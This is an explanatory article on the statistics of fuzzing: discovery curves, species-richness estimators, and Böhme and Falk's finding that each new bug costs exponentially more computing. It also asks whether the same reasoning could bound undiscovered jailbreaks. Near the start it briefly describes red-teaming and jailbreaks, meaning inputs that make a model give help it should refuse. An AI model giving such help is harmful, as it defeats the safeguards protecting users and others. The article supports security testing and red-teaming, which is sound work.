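# The rising cost of finding each new bug by fuzzing, and whether the same statistics can bound undiscovered jailbreaks

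## What does fuzzing do, and what does it leave unknown?

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on very large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes or other errors. Barton Miller and colleagues proposed it in 1990, and it has become one of the main ways of finding security holes. The tool that generates the inputs is called a fuzzer, and one continuous run of a fuzzer on one program is called a campaign. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which runs fuzzers on more than 1,000 open-source projects, has helped their developers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker can exploit) and 36,000 bugs.

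Many fuzzing campaigns end without a crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes a week-long campaign on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. The fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), tried 973 million inputs and saw no crash. Whoever runs such a campaign has to decide whether to stop, and what a week without crashes is evidence of. AFL's display was little help. After 12 hours, about 18 minutes had passed since AFL last found a new path, or route of execution through the program's code. The next 12 hours produced only about 150 more paths, which is some reason to stop, but AFL had found the latest of them just 31 seconds earlier. An estimate of the odds of a new find based on the time since the last one can change by four orders of magnitude within a minute.

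A week of fuzzing without a crash could mean that the program is sound. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) point out that the fuzzer may also have never reached the faulty code, or may not work at all. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, repeating each pairing 20 times for 23 hours, and chose program versions in which unusually many bugs had been recorded. No fuzzer found any bugs in seven of the 24 programs.

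Developers of AI models face the same question. Before release, they red-team a model by sampling inputs in deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, so that they can fix the faults. Their targets include jailbreaks, which are inputs that make the model give help that its training or filters should make it refuse. A red team that stops finding new jailbreaks also has to judge how many it has missed.

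### The fuzzing loop

Most modern fuzzers run the same loop, which *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) sets out in pseudocode. The tester supplies seed inputs, such as a few small valid pictures for an image library. The fuzzer picks a seed, changes it at random, runs the program on the result and records what happened. If the run showed something new, the fuzzer adds the changed input to the seeds. It repeats this until it reaches a goal or runs out of time.

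The changes are crude. According to *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a typical fuzzer flips or deletes a bit, inserts a random value, or does simple arithmetic on existing values. Fuzzers make up for this with speed. The libjpeg-turbo campaign averaged about 1,600 inputs a second.

The fuzzer also needs a way to detect errors. A crash is easy to detect, but a program that reads past the end of its memory buffer may keep running with garbage data and appear to work normally. Testers therefore often build the program with a checker such as AddressSanitizer, which turns memory errors of this kind into immediate crashes. The fuzzer doesn't record an error that neither crashes the program nor sets off a checker, such as a wrong answer, however often it triggers that error.

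### Blackbox and greybox fuzzing

A blackbox fuzzer generates inputs without regard to what earlier inputs did. A greybox fuzzer keeps inputs that reached new code and mutates them to make new ones. A whitebox fuzzer analyses the program's code to work out an input for each path, which takes much more computing time per input. The survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) says the borders between these categories are blurry, but the leading fuzzers of 2025, such as AFL++ and libFuzzer, are greybox.

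Böhme gave an example of the difference in a talk at Never Work in Theory. A program reads four characters, checks them one at a time, and crashes only if they spell "bad!". Each character can take 256 values, so a blackbox fuzzer that picks all four at random needs $256^4$ inputs on average, or about 4.3 billion.

A greybox fuzzer that starts from one random seed and changes one character at a time must first pick the first position (1 chance in 4) and put a "b" there (1 in 256), which takes 1,024 inputs on average. The fuzzer keeps the new input because it gets past the first check and runs new code. Only one of the two seeds is now useful, so the step to "ba" takes twice as many inputs, 2,048. The last two steps take 3,072 and 4,096. The total is 10,240 inputs, less than 1/400,000 of the blackbox figure.

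The drawback is that the greybox fuzzer's chance of finding a crash changes as it runs. The blackbox fuzzer has the same 1 in 4.3 billion chance on every input. The greybox fuzzer starts with no chance, since no single change turns a typical random seed into "bad!". Once it has a seed that begins with "bad", its chance on each input is 1 in 4,096. Someone who saw no crashes in the first 6,000 inputs and extrapolated from that would have been badly wrong about the next 4,000.

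### Coverage as a stand-in for progress

Bugs are too rare to measure a fuzzer's progress, so fuzzer owners mostly watch coverage, the parts of the program's code that the inputs so far have executed. They may count it in lines, in branches (the alternative routes the program can take at a decision in the code) or in paths. Coverage matters because a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives the example of GStreamer, the media framework of the GNOME desktop. A researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024, after OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing it for seven years. The fuzzers had covered only about 19% of its code.

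Coverage is a respectable way to compare fuzzers. In the experiment with ten fuzzers, Böhme and colleagues found a very strong correlation between the code a fuzzer covered and the bugs it found. But the two measures often disagreed about which fuzzer was better. Where both showed a statistically significant difference between two fuzzers, they favored different ones for 10% to 15% of programs. In *In Bugs We Trust?*, Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) traced much of this disagreement to noise in the bug counts. When they split the same set of programs in half at random, a ranking by coverage on one half predicted the ranking by bugs on the other half better than a ranking by bugs did. On a second benchmark, built for counting bugs, the two rankings were about equally good predictors.

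Coverage is weak evidence that the covered code is sound. GitHub shows a function in a small web server that a fuzzer executed 1,910 times without incident. The function divides by a number that becomes zero when one field of the request is 4,312, and none of the fuzzer's inputs had set the field to that value.

In 2026 the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a very heavily fuzzed video library. Automated tools had executed the vulnerable line of code five million times, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why the tools missed it. The decoder numbers the slices of each video frame and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice here". Real frames have a handful of slices. Only a frame with 65,536 of them has a slice whose number matches the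 marker, and random changes to ordinary videos are very unlikely to produce such a frame.

### Many crashes, few bugs

A fuzzing campaign can report many crashes caused by the same bug. Different inputs can reach the same faulty line by different routes, and AFL treats crashes as distinct when their coverage differs. To measure how much this inflates the count, Klees and colleagues fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, then applied its later patches and grouped the inputs that each patch stopped from crashing the program. AFL had labelled 57,142 inputs "unique", but nine patches stopped all the crashes.

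The ratio varies but is always large. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) used more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 50 known bugs. The ten-fuzzer experiment produced 341,595 bug reports. Software sorted these into 409 groups, which two engineers reviewed by hand and reduced to 235 bugs.

Grouping can also count two bugs as one. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzing the software inside devices, includes two separate overflows that corrupt the same variable. In both cases, the program crashes later, at the same place, when it uses that variable. A tool that sorts crashes by location would report only one bug.

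### Inputs as animals, bugs as species

Böhme built a statistical framework on the similarity between sorting crashes into bugs and sorting insects into species. An ecologist who wants to know how many insect species live in a rain forest can't catch every insect, so she identifies the species in a sample and estimates the total from that. In fuzzing, each input is like a captured insect, and its species is whatever the tester has chosen to distinguish, such as a path, a branch, or a bug. An input takes only one path but usually runs many branches, so when branches are the species, one input can belong to several at once, which changes the statistics somewhat.

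In this analogy, the forest is the set of inputs that the fuzzer can generate by applying its mutation operators to its seeds. This set is smaller than the set of inputs someone could send to the program, and every statistical statement about a campaign covers only the smaller set.

Here is a made-up sample of ten inputs to an image reader, where each letter is a path through the code.

```
species found so far
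5 |                          *  *
4 |                    *  *
3 |           *  *  *
2 |     *  *
1 |  *
  +-------------------------------
     1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10   inputs tried
     A  B  A  C  A  B  D  A  E  A   path taken
```

Path A, perhaps the one where the program immediately rejects a malformed file, turned up five times. Path B turned up twice, which makes it a doubleton. Paths C, D and E turned up once each, which makes them singletons. The number of singletons is usually written $f_1$ and the number of doubletons $f_2$, so here $f_1 = 3$ and $f_2 = 1$.

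Ten other random inputs would have produced a different staircase. The discovery curve is the average of all possible staircases, or the expected number of species found after a given number of inputs. It rises quickly at first because common species show up almost immediately, then slows and levels off at the total number of species that can be found, called the species richness. AFL found 4,944 paths in libjpeg-turbo in the first 12 hours and had only 5,392 by the end of the week. For bugs, the slowdown is so severe that the computing required grows exponentially with the number of new bugs.

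Singletons get so much attention because the sample nearly missed them. D or E could easily have been absent from the chart, and some path about as rare probably is absent. Statisticians' estimators for ecology use this idea to infer the unseen species from the rare ones seen. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, AFL had 447 singletons and 70 doubletons after 12 hours, and 95 singletons and 42 doubletons after 24 hours. In the second 12 hours, it had reached most of the earlier singletons again.

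This also makes careless sorting of crashes a bigger problem than it looks. In five cases, Klees and colleagues found a bug that only one crash had exposed, and a common grouping method would have assigned that crash to a different bug, removing a singleton from the count.

### Number, probability and harm

"How buggy is the program still?" can mean at least three things, and a good answer to one may be useless for the others.

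What fuzzing leaves unknown can mean the number of bugs left, which is the total number of bugs (the species richness) minus those already found, or the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input triggers a bug not yet found. Suppose one program has a single remaining bug, which one input in a thousand triggers. Another has a thousand remaining bugs, each triggered by one input in a billion, and no input triggers more than one. The second program has a thousand times as many remaining bugs, but its residual risk is only one in a million, compared with one in a thousand for the first. More fuzzing will soon find the first program's bug but will find few of the second program's.

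Residual risk also differs from the rate at which a fuzzer triggers bugs, whether new or already known. Xu and colleagues define a "bug detection rate" as the long-run share of runs that trigger a bug, counting repeats. A fuzzer that keeps triggering one known bug has a high bug detection rate even if there is nothing else to find.

The probability depends on the fuzzer as much as on the program. GitHub notes that AFL by default caps its inputs at about one megabyte, and that one vulnerability in the XML library libxml2 needs an input of more than two gigabytes. AFL can't trigger that bug with the cap in place, so the bug adds nothing to AFL's residual risk even though it exists. An attacker who has read the code and understood the flaw can write the two-gigabyte file, or the frame with 65,536 slices, on the first try instead of drawing inputs at random.

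A bug's rarity is also a poor guide to the harm it could do. The FFmpeg vulnerability survived 16 years of testing, yet Carlini and colleagues don't rate it as critical. It lets an attacker write a few bytes outside the proper memory area, and they think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. By contrast, a bug that a GitHub researcher eventually found in DjVuLibre let an attacker take over the computer of anyone who opened a malicious file. Ubuntu's default document viewer has long shipped with DjVuLibre, a library for an old document format. OSS-Fuzz was fuzzing Poppler, the library the same viewer uses for PDFs, but its build left out DjVuLibre, so the chance that the next input would expose a bug there was zero.

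## How much more computing does each new bug take?

Most of the evidence comes from one set of experiments, reported in *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020), which used more than four years of processor time to fuzz almost 300 open-source programs. Böhme and Falk concluded that each new bug takes a roughly constant multiple of the computing already used. Their rule of thumb is that finding one more bug in the same time might take twice as many machines. At that rate, two more bugs would take four times as many machines, and ten more would take 1,024 times as many.

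### The experiments

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each campaign | Campaigns per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 from Google's Fuzzer Test Suite | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| 6 others, including FFmpeg and Wireshark | AFL | 96 hours (90 days for libxml2) | 10 |

The ten long campaigns on libxml2 used more than half of the four years of processor time, so that time was spread very unevenly over the 300 programs.

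Böhme and Falk chose the OSS-Fuzz programs from 1,326 candidates, looking for fast ones that neither crashed nor stopped yielding new coverage in the first few minutes. They discarded the seed inputs that the projects supply, because LibFuzzer often found almost nothing new with them, and started LibFuzzer from scratch on each program. These conditions differ from those in OSS-Fuzz itself, where years of fuzzing have already removed the easy bugs.

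LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so for the OSS-Fuzz programs the two researchers counted how many campaigns had crashed by a given time. Each program in the Fuzzer Test Suite contains at least one known vulnerability, so there they counted how many known vulnerabilities LibFuzzer had exposed. They also measured LibFuzzer's coverage by counting branches and "features", a finer measure that also registers how often an input runs a branch. For AFL, they counted the inputs the fuzzer kept as seeds and measured how much of the memory map it uses to record branches had been filled.

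They simulated multiple machines rather than running hundreds side by side. In their usage, a "machine" is a unit of speed, so two machines generate twice as many inputs a minute as one. To simulate eight machines, they took the log of an ordinary campaign and divided every time stamp by eight. A crash found after six hours then counts as one that eight machines would find in 45 minutes.

The experiments directly measured how bug discovery slows over a single campaign. That is enough to support the conclusion about time, that a tester who has fuzzed for a day needs about another day to find the next bug, then two more days to find the one after that. The conclusion about machines holds only if many machines behave like one very fast machine.

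### Each doubling adds about the same number of finds

The number of new finds rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of simulated machines doubled. Böhme and Falk checked this by fitting a straight line to new finds plotted against the logarithm of the number of machines. They report the fit as R², the share of the variation in new finds that the line accounts for.

On the OSS-Fuzz programs, R² was 98.8% for crashing campaigns, 99.9% for features and 99.6% for branches. On the Fuzzer Test Suite, it was 98.6% for known vulnerabilities with a one-minute time limit and 97.3% with an eight-minute limit. With the one-minute limit, going from 1 machine to 256 (eight doublings) exposed about eight more vulnerabilities, or about one per doubling.

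The OSS-Fuzz curves cover only three doublings, from one machine to eight. If finds had grown with the square root of the number of machines, four times the machines would have found twice as much, and the cost of each new find would have risen far more gently. Over three doublings, a straight line would still have fitted that curve with an R² of about 98%, so the result for crashing campaigns hardly distinguishes square-root growth from a constant number of new finds per doubling. The one-minute vulnerability curve is a harder test because it covers eight doublings. Over that range, square-root growth would have given an R² of only about 89%, well below the measured 98.6%.

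The Fuzzer Test Suite is therefore the best evidence about bugs, but the curve is based on only 25 programs and on flaws that were already known. Undiscovered bugs may well be rarer.

Both bug counts also add up finds across programs. Because LibFuzzer stops at its first crash, the eighth vulnerability on the curve is the first one found in an eighth program. The experiments therefore did not measure how much longer a fuzzer takes to find a second or a tenth bug in the same program, which is what a developer usually wants to know. The evidence on repeated finds within one program is about coverage, where the pattern fits well. For the average program in the Fuzzer Test Suite, R² was 98.1% for features and 96.9% for branches, and only the audio library vorbis fitted noticeably worse.

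The stopping rule may have affected the coverage results too, because a campaign covers no new code after it crashes. Böhme and Falk therefore left out Fuzzer Test Suite programs in which more than 15% of the runs crashed. They describe no such filter for the OSS-Fuzz programs, so some of the slowdown in those two coverage curves may come from campaigns that had already ended.

### Repeating old finds is cheap

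The same experiments led to a second rule, that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find a given set of bugs. One simulated machine took 5 hours and 55 minutes to make 166 OSS-Fuzz campaigns crash, and 512 machines took less than a minute. For the vulnerabilities in the Fuzzer Test Suite, the time fell from 5 hours and 40 minutes to less than a minute.

The simulation guarantees these numbers, so they aren't independent evidence. Whatever the fuzzer did, 5 hours and 55 minutes divided by 512 is 42 seconds. The rule is still useful if adding real machines divides the time in this way. An attacker with 512 machines could then repeat a defender's six hours of work on one machine in under a minute. But if each doubling of machines is worth one bug, running all 512 for the same six hours would find only about nine bugs that the defender missed.

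Böhme and Falk also estimated the chance of finding a particular vulnerability within 20 seconds, using the share of the 20 runs that found it in that time. In the networking library c-ares, every run succeeded on a single machine. In harfbuzz and lcms, no run succeeded even with 1,024 machines, equivalent to almost six hours on one machine. Between these extremes, the chance follows an S-curve as the number of machines doubles. It stays near zero at first, then climbs faster until the number of machines reaches the average needed to find the bug, and then levels off near 100%.

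On the lower part of the S, the chance of finding a particular bug is roughly proportional to the number of machines, so doubling the machines roughly doubles the chance. The data cover only part of this range, because the smallest nonzero chance anyone can observe with 20 runs is 5%. The claim that smaller chances grow in the same way comes from a probability model. Finding more bugs overall can still take many more machines, because bugs differ enormously in rarity and each doubling brings only a few more within reach.

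### Where the rule broke down

The results for AFL were less consistent. Böhme and Falk simulated 1 to 64 machines running for 45 minutes on each of the six programs. For three programs, each doubling of machines added about the same number of new seeds (R² above 97%). For the other three, each doubling added fewer than the one before. Map coverage mostly flattened in the same way. In Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, 64 machines filled no more of AFL's map in 45 minutes than 8 machines did.

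The researchers allowed for this by wording their rule as an upper limit, saying that exponentially more machines find linearly more species "or less". But libxml2 exceeded that limit when its map coverage suddenly rose faster than equal steps would allow. To investigate, they let the campaigns continue for 90 days, equivalent to 2,880 machines running for 45 minutes. The seeds and the map coverage then each followed two straight lines with different slopes, and every line fitted with an R² above 99%.

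They don't say what caused the change. One plausible cause is that AFL got past a check that had been blocking it and reached a large new area of code, as in the "bad!" example but on a larger scale. Someone who extended a line through the first stretch would have had an excellent fit but badly underestimated what AFL went on to find. A good fit to past data doesn't guarantee that the slope will continue, and libxml2 was the only one of the 294 programs they followed long enough to see a change after weeks of fuzzing.

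### Real machines don't add up perfectly

Böhme and Falk acknowledge that their simulation assumes machines lose no time coordinating and can immediately use any seed that another has found. They argue that this makes their estimate of the number of machines needed a lower bound, because any overhead would increase that number.

They also ran a preliminary test with up to 32 fuzzers actually working at the same time. The fuzzers were blackbox in one setup, greybox with separate seed collections in another, and greybox with one shared collection in the last. Without sharing, 32 greybox fuzzers scaled little better than 32 blackbox ones. The number of branches covered still rose by roughly equal steps each time the number of machines doubled, but the steps were much smaller.

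Time and machines aren't interchangeable for greybox fuzzers that don't share their finds. Each fuzzer builds on its own earlier finds, so 32 of them running for an hour all repeat the same early steps, whereas one running for 32 hours goes through those steps once and keeps building on them.

Sharing seeds doesn't remove all the duplicated work either. *Facilitating Parallel Fuzzing with mutually-exclusive Task Distribution* (2021) describes a test in which two copies of AFL fuzzed each of four programs for 24 hours while sharing seeds. The copies often mutated the same seeds and left many others untouched. In a follow-up test, coverage grew more when the two copies' seeds overlapped less.

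Adding cores to a machine can also bring diminishing returns. In *some fuzzing thoughts*, an August 2020 blog post, Falk (gamozolabs, 2020) reported that AFL often reaches 10,000 to 20,000 runs a second on one core, but only 40,000 to 50,000 on a 96-core machine, because the cores spend much of their time waiting for the operating system to start new processes. Falk often saw AFL stop scaling at 20 to 30 cores on medium-sized programs and at 5 to 10 on small ones, whereas LibFuzzer, which works in memory, could keep scaling. In some cases in *UltraFuzz* (2020), fuzzing on all 128 cores gave worse results than fuzzing on 64 and leaving the other 64 idle.

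In a more recent test on real cores, extra hardware added little coverage. *DynamiQ* (2025) tested a system that divides the work among fuzzers to avoid duplication. Averaged over 18 programs, the system covered 3.43% more code on ten cores than on five, and 6.65% more on fifteen than on five. If each doubling of cores added the same amount, the gain at fifteen cores would be about 5.4%, so coverage grew slightly faster than the rule predicts. The range of core counts is too narrow to tell much about the shape of the curve.

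### The Google example

Böhme and Falk illustrate their rule with an imaginary case. Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines for a month and stopped finding new bugs. It then uses 2.5 million machines, 100 times as many, for another month and finds and fixes five critical bugs. How many critical bugs could an attacker with the same fuzzer still find in a month?

An attacker with 250 million machines, 100 times as many as Google, should find at most five more bugs, because under the rule another hundredfold increase in machines should yield five more. The two researchers estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google, has about a 15% chance or less of finding a bug.

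The 15% looks too low. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, and it found five bugs, so one doubling should find

$$\frac{5}{\log_2 100} \approx \frac{5}{6.64} \approx 0.75$$

bugs on average. If the number of finds varies around that average in the usual way for rare, independent events (a Poisson distribution), the chance of finding at least one is about 53%.

They give no derivation for their figure, but there is a likely one:

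$$\frac{\log 2}{\log 100} \approx 0.15$$

This is the share of a hundredfold increase that a single doubling represents. It would be the right average if the hundredfold increase had found one bug. Multiplying it by five bugs gives 0.75 again. The 15% therefore most likely leaves out the factor of five and is the chance of finding one particular bug of the five. The words "or less" cover programs like Wireshark, where finds slow down more than the rule predicts, but 15% is still not the upper limit.

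Even 53% probably understates the risk. An attacker would start afresh with different random inputs, but the 53% is calculated as if they carried on where Google stopped. Google may have missed some fairly common bugs by bad luck, and the attacker has a good chance of hitting them. Together, Google and the attacker would try three times as many inputs as Google did alone. For a blackbox fuzzer, the attacker can therefore expect to find as many new bugs as Google would by tripling its inputs, about 1.2, and the chance of finding at least one rises to about 70%. An attacker with only as many machines as Google could expect to find 0.75 new bugs.

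The example's main point still holds, because using 247.5 million more machines than Google did to find five bugs would be absurd. But a defender who treated the 15% as a safety margin against an attacker with twice the resources would be much too confident.

### Better fuzzers or more machines?

When Böhme and Falk asked security researchers on Twitter what the results meant in practice, several recommended improving the fuzzer. Andrey Konovalov suggested building a better one instead of scaling up an existing one. Cornelius Aschermann objected that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed. Better ways of mutating inputs, or better feedback about the effects of those mutations, could cut the computing needed "by orders of magnitude". His example was a fuzzer that follows the grammar of its inputs, so that it avoids files that the program would immediately reject.

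Böhme and Falk agreed, and compared even small improvements in the odds of discovery to compound interest. That comparison is hard to reconcile with their own rule, under which making a fuzzer twice as likely to trigger every bug has exactly the same effect as doubling the number of machines, and finds about one more bug. To do much better, an improvement must be very large or help most with the rare bugs. Both kinds of improvement occur. In the "bad!" example, switching from blackbox to greybox fuzzing cut the average number of inputs needed by a factor of about 420,000, which is equivalent to doubling the number of machines almost 19 times.

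Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, saw an effect of this kind when they ran AFL for 24 hours at a time on programs containing 861 artificially planted bugs. AFL found 15 of the bugs without a dictionary and 655 with one, where the dictionary was a simple list of constants taken from the compiled program. The test overstates the dictionary's benefit, because most of the planted bugs crash the program only when part of the input matches a particular four-byte value, which the dictionary often contains. Still, running AFL without the dictionary on any realistic number of extra machines would not have found as many bugs.

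Improvements on ordinary programs are smaller, but a gain of a few percent in coverage can represent a large saving in computing. In *Fuzzing at Scale*, Nikolić and Jain (2024) found that AFL++ covered 11% to 14% more code than AFL. If doubling the cores adds about 3.4%, as in *DynamiQ*, AFL would need three or four doublings, or around ten times as many cores, to catch up. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different fuzzers and programs, but it shows why Böhme and Falk recommend comparing fuzzers by the time they take to reach the same coverage or find the same bugs.

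Even that comparison depends on when one makes it. Falk (gamozolabs) describes an experiment in which a fuzzer that mutated its inputs heavily reached the same coverage about ten times sooner than one that mutated them less. Later in the run, the lighter mutator overtook it, probably because heavy mutation was ruining inputs that had got deep into the program. For a week-long campaign, Falk would have chosen the lighter mutator.

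In *Preprint survey*, a review of the experiments on his blog, Hamelin argued that smarter fuzzing only delays the rise in computing per bug. A better fuzzer finds a new batch of bugs, but once it has found the easy ones, the computing it needs for each new bug starts to rise exponentially too. This seems right for any single improvement, and it doesn't conflict with Aschermann's point. Testers can avoid the rise as long as someone keeps improving the fuzzer, and each improvement helps mainly at the start.

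The same reasoning favors using a variety of fuzzers. Running one fuzzer for a year instead of a month adds about 3.6 doublings of its running time, whereas a different fuzzer has different easy bugs and starts where new ones take little computing to find. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* predicts, without having measured it, that twelve different fuzzers running for a month will find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year.

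Testers can put off the rise in computing per bug by moving on to other programs, until they run out of neglected ones. Henk Poley suggested in another of the Twitter replies that "fuzzing everything a little" should be lucrative. Nikolić and Jain later did this with 5,467 Ubuntu programs, running two fuzzers for three days each on 30 cores, or only about 47 minutes of processor time per program. They found 4,908 bugs in 675 programs, and the count was still climbing when they stopped. The number of bugs is probably too high, because they counted every distinct crash trace as a bug, but hundreds of programs clearly contained bugs that took little computing to find. They didn't repeat the exercise on the OSS-Fuzz programs, where they thought a few more days of fuzzing were very unlikely to find anything new.

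### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

Böhme and Falk published their data and scripts and invited others to test the rule on different fuzzers, programming languages and kinds of species. No one seems to have published a direct replication of the bug results.

The closest thing to an independent check is the study by Bundt and colleagues, which ran eight fuzzers in campaigns of up to 28 days and used 83.5 years of processor time, about twenty times as much as the original study. New coverage grew linearly at first and then logarithmically, with the change commonly coming after about an hour. This supports the rule for coverage after the early phase of a campaign, but suggests that it doesn't apply to the first hour, when doubling the time comes closer to doubling the coverage found.

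Bundt and colleagues' results for real bugs are harder to interpret. The programs contained at least 50 publicly reported bugs in addition to the planted ones, and none of the eight fuzzers found any of them. One possible reason is that the computing needed for each new bug grows exponentially. In the database SQLite, the inputs known to trigger the reported bugs run 10,454 blocks of code, and the fuzzers never reached 34% of those blocks. But the setup also hid bugs. Most of the reported bugs show up only with a checker such as AddressSanitizer, which they hadn't switched on. The 17 in the network tool tcpdump need command-line options that they didn't use, so no amount of computing would have exposed those bugs in that setup.

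Four of the reported bugs were in the file-identification tool *file*. In a later experiment that Bundt and colleagues mention, much improved versions of AFL++ and Honggfuzz occasionally found three of them in 24-hour runs. At least one of the three can be detected only with AddressSanitizer, so the result is partly due to that checker as well as to the better fuzzers.

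## Why would the cost rise exponentially, and when would it not?

The cost rises exponentially if bugs are spread evenly across orders of magnitude of rarity, so that about as many have odds of being triggered by a test input between one in a thousand and one in two thousand as between one in a million and one in two million. Böhme and Falk explain their own curves this way. If the odds follow another pattern, the cost can rise far more slowly, and some of these slower increases look almost exponential over the range measured so far.

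### The discovery curve

Suppose each input has a chance $p_i$ of showing species $i$. It misses that species with chance $1-p_i$, so $n$ independent inputs all miss it with chance $(1-p_i)^n$, and at least one of them shows it with chance $1-(1-p_i)^n$. Adding up these chances over all species gives the expected number found:

$$S(n)=\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

Böhme and Falk took this formula from Böhme's species framework. It holds even when one input belongs to several species, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. But each $p_i$ must stay constant throughout the campaign, which is true only of a blackbox fuzzer.

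If each input has a small probability $p$ of triggering a bug, the chance of finding the bug within $n$ inputs is very close to $1-e^{-pn}$. This depends only on the product of $p$ and $n$, so every rare bug has the same S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of $n$, and halving $p$ shifts the curve right by one doubling of $n$. The curve is steepest at $n=1/p$, where the chance reaches 63%. The chance rises from 10% to 90% over about four and a half doublings.

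Doubling the number of inputs doesn't quite double even a small chance of discovery, because some of the extra hits only find the same bug again. Böhme and Falk give the example of rolling six dice instead of one, which makes getting at least one six about four times as likely, not six times.

### How S-curves add up to a straight line

A program might have one bug that a random input has a one in 2 chance of triggering, another with a one in 4 chance, another with a one in 8 chance, and so on. These are the chances of having found some of those bugs.

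| Odds per input | After 1,024 inputs | After 2,048 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 256 | 98% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 512 | 86% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,024 | 63% | 86% |
| 1 in 2,048 | 39% | 63% |
| 1 in 4,096 | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 8,192 | 12% | 22% |

Doubling the number of inputs gives each bug the chance of being found that the next more common bug had before. The column of chances moves down one row, and the total grows by one nearly certain find at the top. The expected number of bugs found rises from 10.3 to 11.3, and the next doubling raises it to 12.3. This number grows linearly with the logarithm of $n$, and each new bug takes as many inputs as the whole campaign so far.

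If there are $d$ bugs at each halving of the probability that an input triggers a bug, doubling the number of inputs finds $d$ more bugs, so finding one more multiplies the inputs needed by $2^{1/d}$. If $d$ is 10, each new bug increases the total number of inputs by about 7%. The growth is still exponential, but a tester might not notice it for a while.

Böhme and Falk's simulation works in this way. For each species they drew a number $X$ uniformly between 0 and 32, and set the chance that one machine finds the species within the time limit to $2^{-X}$. The chances thus run from certainty down to about one in 4.3 billion. With 1,000 species spread over 32 halvings, each doubling of machines should find about

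$$\frac{1000}{32}\approx 31$$

more. The first doubling finds only about 23, because the most common species are already certain finds, but the steps soon settle at 31. Going from one machine to $2^{20}$, about a million, finds some 606 more species.

They also ran the simulation with 1, 10 and 100 species. One species gives a single S-curve, and the line gets straighter as the number of species grows. Their charts stop at $2^{20}$ machines, when about 350 of the 1,000 species are still missing. If the charts went on to $2^{32}$, only about ten would be left and the line would flatten, because the cost rises exponentially only while there are rarer bugs to find.

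### Equally likely bugs

If all the bugs have the same odds of being found, their S-curves are identical and the total is one big S-curve. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which someone tries to complete a set of cards by buying one random card at a time. With 100 equally common cards, the first purchase always gives a new one, the last missing card takes 100 purchases on average, and the whole set takes about 519.

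Böhme and Falk use baseball card collecting to explain why new bugs get harder to find, but the cost of each new card doesn't rise exponentially if all cards are equally common. The cost of the next new card is inversely proportional to the number still missing, so it has only doubled by the time the collector has half the set. Böhme and Falk do list equal odds as an exception to their rule that the cost rises exponentially.

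A defender can be worse off when every bug is equally hard to find than when each new bug takes exponentially more testing. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours on average to show up, so one appears about every 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs at a steady rate, which leaves 99.9% of them. An attacker still needs only about 1,000 hours to find a bug, and the defender has almost certainly not fixed it.

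Böhme and Falk also tried a milder variation, drawing each species' chance of being discovered by one machine uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, one machine then finds half the species and ten machines find about 91%. They rejected this as unrealistic because so little would be left to find.

### What "power law" means here

Böhme and Falk say their rule depends on species following a power law, and they give the 80/20 principle as an example. People usually take this to mean that the $i$-th most common species has probability proportional to $i^{-a}$, for some $a$ above 1. With $a=2$, the second species is a quarter as likely as the first, and the third is a ninth as likely.

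In the simulation, the odds fall by about the same factor from each species to the next, whereas under a rank law that factor gets smaller and smaller. Böhme and Falk say that the most common species in their simulation is about twice as likely as the next, "and so on". That would be true if there were 32 species, but the simulation spreads 32 halvings over 1,000 species, so each is on average only about 2% likelier than the next.

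The label "power law" is defensible in another sense. If the species' probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the number of species with probability between $p$ and $p+dp$ is proportional to $dp/p$, and $1/p$ is a power of $p$. But this is the borderline case, and the paper's conclusion is false under an ordinary rank law.

To see why, count the species that $n$ inputs will probably have shown, which are roughly those with odds above $1/n$. If $p_i=Ci^{-a}$, where $C$ is a constant, these are the species with

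$$i<(Cn)^{1/a}$$

so $S(n)$ grows in proportion to $n^{1/a}$. Adding up the S-curves exactly changes the constant but not the power. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, collect the mathematics of samples from populations with infinitely many species, including power laws.

Finding $k$ bugs takes a number of inputs proportional to $k^a$. With $a=2$, for example, finding twice as many bugs takes four times as many inputs. Each new bug still takes more inputs than the last, but it increases the total by a smaller percentage.

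The table below compares the cases. Its last three columns give the number of inputs needed to find the next bug, as a multiple of the number needed to find the first.

| Pattern of odds | Bugs found after $n$ inputs | Next bug after 10 | After 50 | After 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equally likely bugs | $100(1-e^{-pn})$ | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
| Rank law with $a=2$ | proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ | 21 | 101 | 181 |
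| Five bugs per halving | about $5\log_2 n$ | 4 | 1,024 | 262,144 |
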